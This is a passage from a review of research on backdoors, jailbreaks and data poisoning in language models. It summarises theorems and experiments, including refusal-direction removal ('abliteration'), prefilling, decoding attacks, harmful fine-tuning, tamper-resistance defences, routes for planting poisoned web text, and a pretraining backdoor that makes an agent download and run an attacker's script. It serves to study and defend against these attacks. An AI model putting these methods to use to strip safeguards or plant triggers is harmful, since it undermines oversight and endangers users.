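*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to remove a backdoor without detecting it. It builds on an old method for correcting a faulty program without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. The method computes x + y by picking a random u, having P compute x + u and y − u, and then having P add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three calls to P fails 15% of the time, so the answer is wrong at most 45% of the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u is almost certainly right.

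The same idea works on a model if the true answers have enough structure. Suppose they are close to a linear function of n input numbers, and the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To get a safe answer at x\*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x\*, queries the model at both and extrapolates. The proof's main lemma shows how to choose the points so that each, taken alone, is a typical random input, which a backdoor in a generally accurate model rarely affects. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. However, it guarantees an error of at most δ only if the model is already accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 1,000 input numbers, that is δ/20,000. A version for polynomials of degree d multiplies errors by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ.

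Goldwasser and colleagues can clean the whole model when its inputs are yes-or-no values. They write the true answer as a weighted sum of simple patterns and assume that every non-zero weight is at least τ. This holds for shallow decision trees, for example. If the model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², an attacker can't hide any of these patterns or add a convincing false one. The defender can then find the patterns by querying the model, re-estimate their weights from clean data and discard the rest of the model. The cleaned model is practically independent of the attacker's choices.

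The defender can check the model's accuracy on a sample, but generally has to assume that the true answers have a particular structure. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because when the answers have no structure, cleaning a model is no easier than training a new one. Language models seem unlikely to meet these assumptions, since prompts aren't spread evenly over any simple space and nobody has shown that good replies are close to a linear function or a shallow decision tree. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

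### Prompts that defeat refusal training

The best-known theorem about jailbreaks comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They prove that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rare without removing it entirely, some prompt will bring it out, provided certain assumptions hold. They give every sentence a score from −1 (bad) to +1 (good) for the behaviour in question, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

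P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

in which P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well and α is the initial weight of the bad part. They assume that P₋ has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever the prompt. They also assume that P₋ and P₊ stay distinguishable. On average, each further sentence drawn from P₋ must provide more than a fixed amount β of evidence that it came from P₋ and not P₊. (The measure of evidence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of

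(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score falls below γ + ε.

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which part of the mixture is producing the text. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of P₋ are α/(1 − α) multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s). Each sentence drawn from P₋ multiplies these odds by roughly e^β or more, so they grow exponentially with the number of sentences, and a short prompt can overcome even a tiny α. If α is e⁻²⁰ (about two in a billion), β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Choosing the best of n answers adds only (log n)/β sentences to the required prompt. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, lengthens the required prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's length.

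Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, sampled sentences from it and gave them to the original model as a prompt. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, as their estimates of α and β predicted. The default instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

The assumption that the behaviour has non-zero probability is easy to meet, because language models normally give every token some probability. The other assumptions are more doubtful. The bad part has to keep behaving badly after every prompt, including one that argues against the behaviour, and the two parts have to stay distinguishable however long the text becomes. Wolf and colleagues can relax the second condition to let the difference shrink slowly, but the prompts then have to be longer. They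 acknowledge that nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, which is why they used a fine-tuned copy. They also acknowledge that their scores cover only the next sentence, whereas dangerous instructions usually have to stay accurate for many sentences. The behaviours they tested, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, are also quite different from the requests that developers most want models to refuse.

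The paper also reports that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the pre-trained one. It conjectures that refusal training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt. The theorem covers only attackers who don't change the weights, but anyone with an open-weight model can change them.

### How poisoning damage grows

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how much a share ε of corrupted training data harms a model's general quality. They measure the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) on clean text. In their training runs, which included models with 774 million parameters, Δ was roughly Cεᵃ, where the exponent a wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

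A fractional exponent is surprising because a smooth theory provably gives a = 2 in general. In such a theory, a small amount of poison shifts the trained weights by an amount proportional to ε. Clean-text error is at its minimum before the shift, so its slope there is zero, and the damage grows with the square of the shift, and so as ε². A fractional exponent therefore means that some part of the problem must not be smooth.

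Their candidate is heavy-tailed data, in which a few rare examples carry a lot of information. In a simplified regression model, the chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), and the learner clips every example at a level τ. A higher τ keeps more of the rare information but gives poison more influence. The best compromise depends on how much data there is for each parameter:

- If the ratio of parameters to examples stays fixed, the damage is of order τ^(−q) + ετ². Choosing the best τ gives Δ ∝ ε^(q/(q+2)).
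- If data is so plentiful that every parameter sees many clean examples, the damage is of order (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)², and the best τ gives Δ ∝ ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2 the exponents are 1/2 and 1, and simulations of the simplified model matched both formulas. With a fixed ratio, a poisoned example can affect a parameter that has only a few clean examples to outweigh it, whereas with plentiful data, clean examples dilute the poison's effect on every parameter.

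A fixed number of documents planted by an attacker does less general harm as the training set grows. If the training set becomes ten times larger, the documents' share ε falls to a tenth, so the damage falls by a factor of about 3.2 if the exponent is 1/2 and by a factor of 10 if it is 1.

This need not contradict *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), because that result concerns what the model does when a trigger appears, while Halder and colleagues measure only its quality on clean text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest run, planted a simple backdoor in those poisoning experiments. Ordinary documents rarely contain the trigger, so adding more of them may do little to weaken the backdoor. The parameter with few clean examples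 is a suggestive parallel, but the theory doesn't derive a constant number of documents, or any number, for planting a backdoor.

The theory is also least certain for very small amounts of poison. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poisoned data than backdoor studies do, and they warn that the scaling they saw in language models may not continue as ε approaches zero. The exact results hold only for the simplified model. Their explanation of real pre-training, in which limited training time acts like clipping, depends on assumptions they haven't proved.

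### What can exist and what occurs

None of these theorems gives a probability that a particular model on a hub has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 constructions show that an attacker could build certain backdoors, but not that anyone has. Searching released models can't settle this either, since finding nothing would be equally consistent with there being no undetectable backdoors and with there being many.

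The theorems also don't show that practical detection is futile. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, accept that no detector can be complete, yet their best method ranked a word that named the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. They built those backdoors with ordinary fine-tuning, and reordering the model's hidden units was enough to hide them from that method. An attacker who can evade detection so easily has little reason to compile cryptography into a transformer. How often attackers do either is an empirical question, but inspecting models could never show how often they plant truly undetectable backdoors.

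## Experiments on jailbreaking open-weight models

Jailbreaks are much easier to study by experiment than undetectable backdoors. A researcher can download a model, send it requests it should refuse, and count how many it answers before and after an attack. An attack can change the prompt, the decoding or the weights. Any user can change the prompt, but changing the decoding requires control over the program that runs the model, and changing the weights requires a copy of them. Much of the best-known work from 2023 and 2024 dealt with prompts and decoding. The open question now is whether a developer can release weights whose safeguards survive editing.

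### Changing the prompt

People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, usually as role-plays or pretexts. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for jailbreaks with a method called GCG. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps adjusting the string until the model is likely to start its answer by agreeing. At each step, it uses the model's gradients to estimate which single-token swaps would most raise the probability of that opening, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. The finished string usually looks like gibberish. Targeting only the opening often works because, once an answer starts with agreement, the most likely continuation is the requested content.

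Computing gradients requires the weights, so the researchers developed their strings on open models. Some of the strings also worked on closed models, which the researchers could only query. This result is the main experimental basis for the worry that attackers will use open models to find weaknesses in closed ones.

Someone with an open model's weights has quicker ways to misuse it than searching for a jailbreak prompt. Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect that an effective prompt exists, but finding it takes computing time. Prompt attacks matter more when a company hosts an open-weight model for other people, because its customers can usually change only the prompt.

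### Changing the decoding

Refusal training changes the probabilities a model returns, but the program that runs the model controls how tokens are selected from them. Huang, Gupta and colleagues exploited this in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023) by varying the decoding settings without changing the prompt or the weights. One such setting is the temperature, which controls how often the program selects less likely tokens.

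Suppose a model gives a 97% probability to a token that starts a refusal and 3% to one that starts an answer. A program that always picks the most likely token gets a refusal every time. If the program samples in proportion to the probabilities, it gets an answer 3% of the time, and the chance of at least one answer in 50 tries is about 78%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to one, which raises the chance of an answer from 3% to about 15%. A developer who tests a model only at its default settings would miss these differences.

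*Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that overrides the model's choice of tokens. It forces the answer to begin by agreeing to the request, and intervenes again if the text later turns towards a refusal. None of the model's own settings can prevent this, because the program never has to accept the model's most probable token.

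The simplest attack of this type is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested it with a single stock opening, which they did not optimise. They used three standard collections of harmful requests and had another model judge the answers. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, prefilling raised the success rate from 13% to 20% on BeaverTails, from 5% to 10% on AdvBench and from 7% to 11% on HarmBench.

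These gains are small for an attack that skips the tokens in which refusals normally appear. The model usually produced something harmless even after an agreeable opening, so its refusals can't depend only on the first few words. Smaller models were more vulnerable. On BeaverTails, the rate for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 16% to 37%. Kuo and colleagues point out that a better opening might do more, so their results are closer to the minimum effect of prefilling than to its full strength.

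### Removing refusals from the weights

An attacker who can edit the weights can remove the refusals for good. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues explained why this is so easy in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). One can picture the hidden state that a layer computes from a prompt as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmful and harmless prompts tend to end up in different regions of this space. The refusal direction is the line from the average harmless point to the average harmful one:

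r = (mean of h over harmful prompts − mean of h over harmless prompts), scaled to length 1.

A prompt's position along this line largely determines whether the model refuses. To remove the refusal, the attacker subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along r:

h′ = h − (h · r) r.

In two dimensions, if r points straight up, the point (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The subtraction leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged, which is why the model keeps most of its knowledge and fluency. The attacker can build the subtraction into the weights, so the altered model refuses almost nothing and needs no special software. Users of open models call this "abliteration", and altered copies circulate on model hubs.

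The attack requires no training. Kuo and colleagues estimated the direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. On the unprotected 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate rose from 13% to 85% on BeaverTails and to 97% on both AdvBench and HarmBench. A version of the attack that applied the same edit to every question lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.0% to 67.0%.

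A single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. When Kuo and colleagues plotted the hidden states of an altered 1-billion-parameter model, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups before the model began to answer. By 128 tokens into the answer, the hidden states of successfully jailbroken prompts had moved among those of the harmless prompts, but so had the hidden states of several harmful prompts that the model refused.

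Fine-tuning also removes refusals, and the attacker doesn't need to know where in the model they are represented. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, and that training on harmless data can weaken it by accident. Both results fit the view that refusal training is a shallow change that leaves the model's knowledge in place. An attacker can also poison the fine-tuning data to install a jailbreak that works only when the prompt contains a trigger.

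According to Casper and colleagues, even the best ordinary safety training has consistently failed within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. (In each step, the software adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.)

### Training a model to resist tampering

Because refusals are so easy to remove, a developer could try to train a model that resists this. Two well-known attempts are TAR (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2025) and SEAM (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025).

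TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates attacks during training. In each round, the software makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for several steps and measures how readily the copy prefers harmful answers to refusals. It then adjusts the original weights θ to reduce that measure, so the quantity it minimises is

L(θ) = average over simulated attacks of [harmfulness of attack(θ)].

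The aim is to find weights from which fine-tuning makes little progress towards harmful behaviour. A second term penalises the model if it gets worse at ordinary text or if its hidden states on that text drift from their original values.

SEAM lets an attacker fine-tune the model but makes the fine-tuning damage it. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g₂ the gradient of the loss on ordinary text. An attacker who takes a small step of size η to reduce the first loss moves the weights by −ηg₁, which changes the second loss by approximately −η(g₁ · g₂). If the two gradients point in opposite directions, g₁ · g₂ is negative and the loss on ordinary text goes up. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the two gradients point in directions as opposite as possible. Fine-tuning it to answer harmful requests should then produce a model that is bad at everything. SEAM also trains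 the model to refuse harmful requests and to give harmful answers a low probability.

Both methods assume an attacker who uses gradients. Removing the refusal direction is a single piece of arithmetic on the weights, so it never follows the paths that TAR makes unproductive or SEAM makes destructive. Kuo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with each safeguard and then removed the refusal direction, with these results:

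| Safeguard | BeaverTails success, no attack | Refusal direction removed, one version chosen in advance | Refusal direction removed, best of 96 versions | MMLU score before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | not reported | 85% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% | 47.4% |

The headline figures, in the "best of 96" column, make the attack look more effective than it would be in practice. Kuo and colleagues altered one of the model's 32 layers at a time, at three strengths, and counted a request as answered if any of the 96 altered models gave a harmful answer. A real attacker could run all 96, but would then have to work out which answer was any good. Judging 96 answers per request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 200, and its mistakes were independent, 38% of requests would count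 as answered even if all the answers were harmless.

SEAM fails even against far fewer than the full 96 versions. A single version, chosen because it had worked well on other requests, succeeded 58% of the time on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench. On HarmBench, a single version succeeded only 8% of the time, but five versions reached 90%, close to the 93% for all 96. Against TAR on BeaverTails, one version chosen in advance reached 6%, barely above the 5% for the model with no attack, and ten reached 15%.

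TAR's figures are also inconsistent within the paper. For the same best-of-96 attack, the main comparison gives 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, while a breakdown by number of tries gives 68% and 77%. If the breakdown is right, the 33% must be wrong, because a single version chosen in advance already reaches 40% in the breakdown. On BeaverTails, TAR's figure rises from 26% in the main comparison to 83% in a later one, which uses a different judge and a held-out set of requests. SEAM's rises from 73% to 98% and the unprotected model's from 85% to 99%. TAR resists the attack better than SEAM in each comparison, but whether it stops most attempts or only a few depends on which of the paper's results are right.

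Some of TAR's resistance may come from the model being less capable. Its MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 47.4%, so it lost about half of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. The TAR model also refused 2.4% of harmless instructions, compared with 0.1% for the original.

The attacks can be more effective together. On the 3-billion-parameter SEAM model, prefilling alone succeeded on 20% of BeaverTails requests and removing the refusal direction alone on 41%, but combining them succeeded on 80%. Results varied between model families. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, prefilling alone raised the rate from 1% to 34%, more than removing the refusal direction did. A safeguard that looks strong against one attack on one model may therefore fail against a simple variation.

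#### Training against the removal itself

Kuo and colleagues propose a countermeasure called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, it attacks a copy of the model during training, but the simulated attack removes the refusal direction. ART tries the removal at every layer, picks the layer where removal makes harmful answers most likely, and adjusts the weights to make those answers less likely in the altered copy. A second loss term keeps the unaltered model refusing harmful requests.

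On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM cut the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR cut the rate from 76% to 55%. With ART alone, the model also refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from none.

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, under the stricter of the two judges, ART reduced success from 99% to 65% but had no effect on a fine-tuning attack, which succeeded 77% of the time with or without it. That attack used 1,000 examples, only a tenth of them harmful. SEAM, a defence designed against fine-tuning, lowered the fine-tuning attack's success rate only to 73%. TAR and ART together did best, with attack success rates of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for removal of the refusal direction.

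These results probably overstate how well ART works, because it trains the model against almost the same attack used in the test. Kuo and colleagues computed each direction only from the last token of the prompt and altered one layer at a time. An attacker who knew about ART could compute directions from other tokens or alter several layers at once. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first step, and none of the defences they tested brought the success rate back down to the level of an unattacked model.

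### TamperBench

Claims of tamper resistance have often failed independent testing. Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at most. One reason is that fine-tuning attacks have many settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, and a defence that stops one combination may fail against another.

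Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to make such tests comparable. They tested nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, most of them with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, to imitate accidental tampering. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data, including training in other languages and "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful examples with the tricks of a jailbreak prompt. The ninth disturbed the model's internal representations while it was running. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, much as a persistent attacker would.

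They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of attempts succeeded. An advantage of this method is that a model gets a low score if it agrees to answer but then writes nonsense.

Hossain and colleagues also required the model to stay capable, counting an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, fell by no more than a tenth of its original value. Without this limit, the search for the most harmful settings lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%. A model this degraded will answer any request, but its answers are unlikely to help a criminal much. The limit is slightly imprecise because the test used only 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, the sampling error is about 2 percentage points,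 while the permitted fall is 4.5.

Even with the limit, for every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning that sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse. It averaged 0.84 across the models. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when the attacker retrained all the weights and 0.81 with a parameter-efficient method that uses less compute. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, though less so.

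In a smaller set of trials, larger models were no safer. After parameter-efficient fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version. A more capable model can write a more specific and convincing answer once it stops refusing, which may explain some of the difference.

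Ordinary safety training also had no consistent effect. Among the Qwen3 models, the versions with instruction and safety training ended up somewhat less harmful after tampering than the raw pre-trained ones. Among the Llama 3 models, the trained versions ended up more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers to harmful requests while refusing about as often as the pre-trained ones.

#### How the defences ranked

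Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the inventors of various defences. The undefended model's worst score was 0.88. TAR did best, lowering it to 0.76, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the original. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the required format, and the rest from wrong answers. The rule about staying capable doesn't count this loss against the defence, because it is relative to each model's own starting score. CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless content apart, left MMLU-Pro intact but reached 0.87, practically the same as no defence. It did help against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, after which its average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

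Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings that each defence's inventors recommended:

- TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made no difference on the other two models.
- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
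- CTRL and T-Vaccine left the Llama models with MMLU-Pro scores of 7–9%, about what guessing would get on a test with ten options per question. The average score under attack was still 0.70 or more.

They also tested two of the defences against a weaker attack, of at most 64 steps with only 2% harmful data, after tuning each defence to resist it. Booster, which trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning makes less progress, cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a raw Llama model. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every version of both defences still ended at 0.82 or higher. Defences of this kind might protect a business that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few bad examples, but they would barely slow down someone trying to remove the safeguards.

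TamperBench probably understates what an attacker could do, since none of its nine attacks removes the refusal direction and it never combines them. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken safeguards, including pruning, merging two models and quantization, which researchers have yet to test properly against tamper-resistant models. They also question whether greater resistance would matter much. Even an attack that takes thousands of steps may need only minutes of computing and cost tens of dollars, although collecting suitable training data could be harder.

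### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Every defence so far tries to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge. A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that even a jailbroken model would lack that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the data before pre-training. The resulting models knew much less about the subject and, as Casper and colleagues report, resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning meant to teach it to them. (O'Brien and Casper co-wrote both papers.) For other methods, independent tests have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge from scratch, rather than just disable its refusals.

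The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. A developer has to decide what to filter before the most compute-intensive stage of training, and may discover a mistake only when that stage ends.

A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats effectively when O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant information in its prompt, for example from a textbook or a scientific paper. An open-weight model with a web search tool might therefore regain much of what filtering took away. Some training methods that disrupt a model's harmful internal states blocked this use of supplied documents, but fine-tuning removed the block. It is less clear how well a filtered model would do on a long practical task. Human experts are better than novices at finding and using technical information, and Casper and colleagues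 suspect that the same is true of language models, but they know of no direct test on large ones.

Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering training data can keep a model from learning a whole scientific field, but does little to prevent simple tendencies such as toxicity or knowledge of narrow scientific topics. They also cite Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who found that filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it's hard to tell whether that result was due to filtering as a method or to the particular filter used.

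#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Computer security is especially hard to filter out of training data, because the knowledge needed to break into software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and secure it. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to do so in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters according to its Hugging Face page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. The company said it removed security-related data but kept general programming tasks. Its stated aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), was not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

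Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of how well a model exploits vulnerabilities in real software, described by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model receives a program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the usual protections switched on. The vulnerabilities are recent and come from widely used software such as the Linux kernel.

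A version of the model trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The removal doubled the share of attacks that failed, but about four in five still succeeded. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more scores from the same test. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement that the new training would otherwise have brought. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%. The removal did what Moonshot wanted in the narrow sense that it moved K3.1 Pro from above this rival to below it.

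This intervention was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with further training, so the base model had already learned from whatever security material its pre-training data contained. Moonshot removed data only from later stages, which Maier identifies as mid-training (further training on selected text after the main pre-training run) and reinforcement learning. Maier also reports that Moonshot found hacking ability rose steadily as this later training grew, though nobody had set out to teach it. Some of the skill presumably comes from general programming practice, which Moonshot kept.

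The scores also don't measure how hard it would be to restore the missing skill. Someone could fine-tune the model on security tasks, and the removed material was not secret. The main obstacle is the cost of training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but as with removing safeguards, only one well-funded group would have to pay it.

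## Experiments on poisoned training data

In these experiments, the attacker can publish text that a developer may train on, but doesn't run the training or modify the finished model. Fendley and colleagues use "persistence" to mean how well the effect of poisoned data lasts when conditions change, for example when the developer trains the model further on clean data. They note that many studies of data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. An attacker who posts text on the web usually doesn't know it, so the effect of that text has to persist through whatever the developer does next.

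### Getting text into the training set

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could do this. They looked at ten large image datasets that publishers distribute as lists of web addresses, without the images. When a domain name on such a list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everybody who downloads the dataset afterwards. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. With $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% of each dataset and 0.79% of the most exposed one.

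Their other attack was on Wikipedia. Editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, but the official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied and the edit would stay in the snapshot permanently. Both attacks have simple remedies. A dataset's publisher can list a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and Wikipedia can copy articles in random order or hold back recent edits. Checking hashes also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized images. The publishers of six of the ten datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, so the prices are now mainly of historical interest. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind.

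Language models learn mostly from general crawls of the web, where an attacker can't predict which pages a developer will keep. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for an attacker who posts comments under other people's web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had a comment section. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The overall chance is therefore

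0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the dataset has to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most attempts would fail only because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 successful comments, which automated posting could easily produce.

This estimate comes from a simulation. Graf and colleagues replaced comments in saved copies of pages and posted nothing on live sites, so they didn't measure how many sites would have blocked a bot. They also tested only one set of filters. Using the same method, they found that online advertisements would be useless to an attacker, because Common Crawl's saved pages don't include the text of ads.

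### How many documents a backdoor needs

The target of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by Souly, Rando and colleagues. Earlier work had measured poison as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, larger models appear safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same percentage.

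Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a computing budget. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model size and data amount, and they ran each one three times with 100 poisoned documents, three times with 250 and three times with 500. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. This behaviour is easy to measure in a model that has only been pre-trained and can't yet follow instructions.

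They measured how far the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's own text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise at the end of training exceeded 200 at every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, and

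420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

For the 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, but the attack worked about equally well. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in each run, after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

In experiments that needed less compute, the researchers continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples again predicted success much better than the share did. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made them less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model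 needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, though they didn't test this directly.

#### The same pattern in fine-tuning

They also poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that the model would refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's service.

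For every poisoned example, these fine-tuning datasets also included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The model therefore always had examples of how its responses should differ with and without the trigger. A real attacker who could contribute only some of the data might not be able to count on this contrast.

Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive a developer's usual fine-tuning. In the Pythia experiments, further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged, but the researchers tested only three arrangements, so they drew no conclusion about why.

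### From pre-training to a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that survival in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. (They credit Souly and colleagues with having already shown it, but Souly and colleagues expressly do not claim to have done so.) They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, and turned them into command-line agents, which answer a request with a command for the computer to run. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change that script at any time without changing the model.

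All the training after pre-training used clean data. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal tasks, plus some safety examples. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO) on 9,369 pairs about harmlessness, each with a better and a worse answer. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks that software could check.

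Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would turn up in ordinary requests on that company's machines. They also compared two kinds of poisoned data. Demonstrations were invented transcripts in which an assistant answers the trigger with the malicious command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that presented the connection between trigger and command as a fact.

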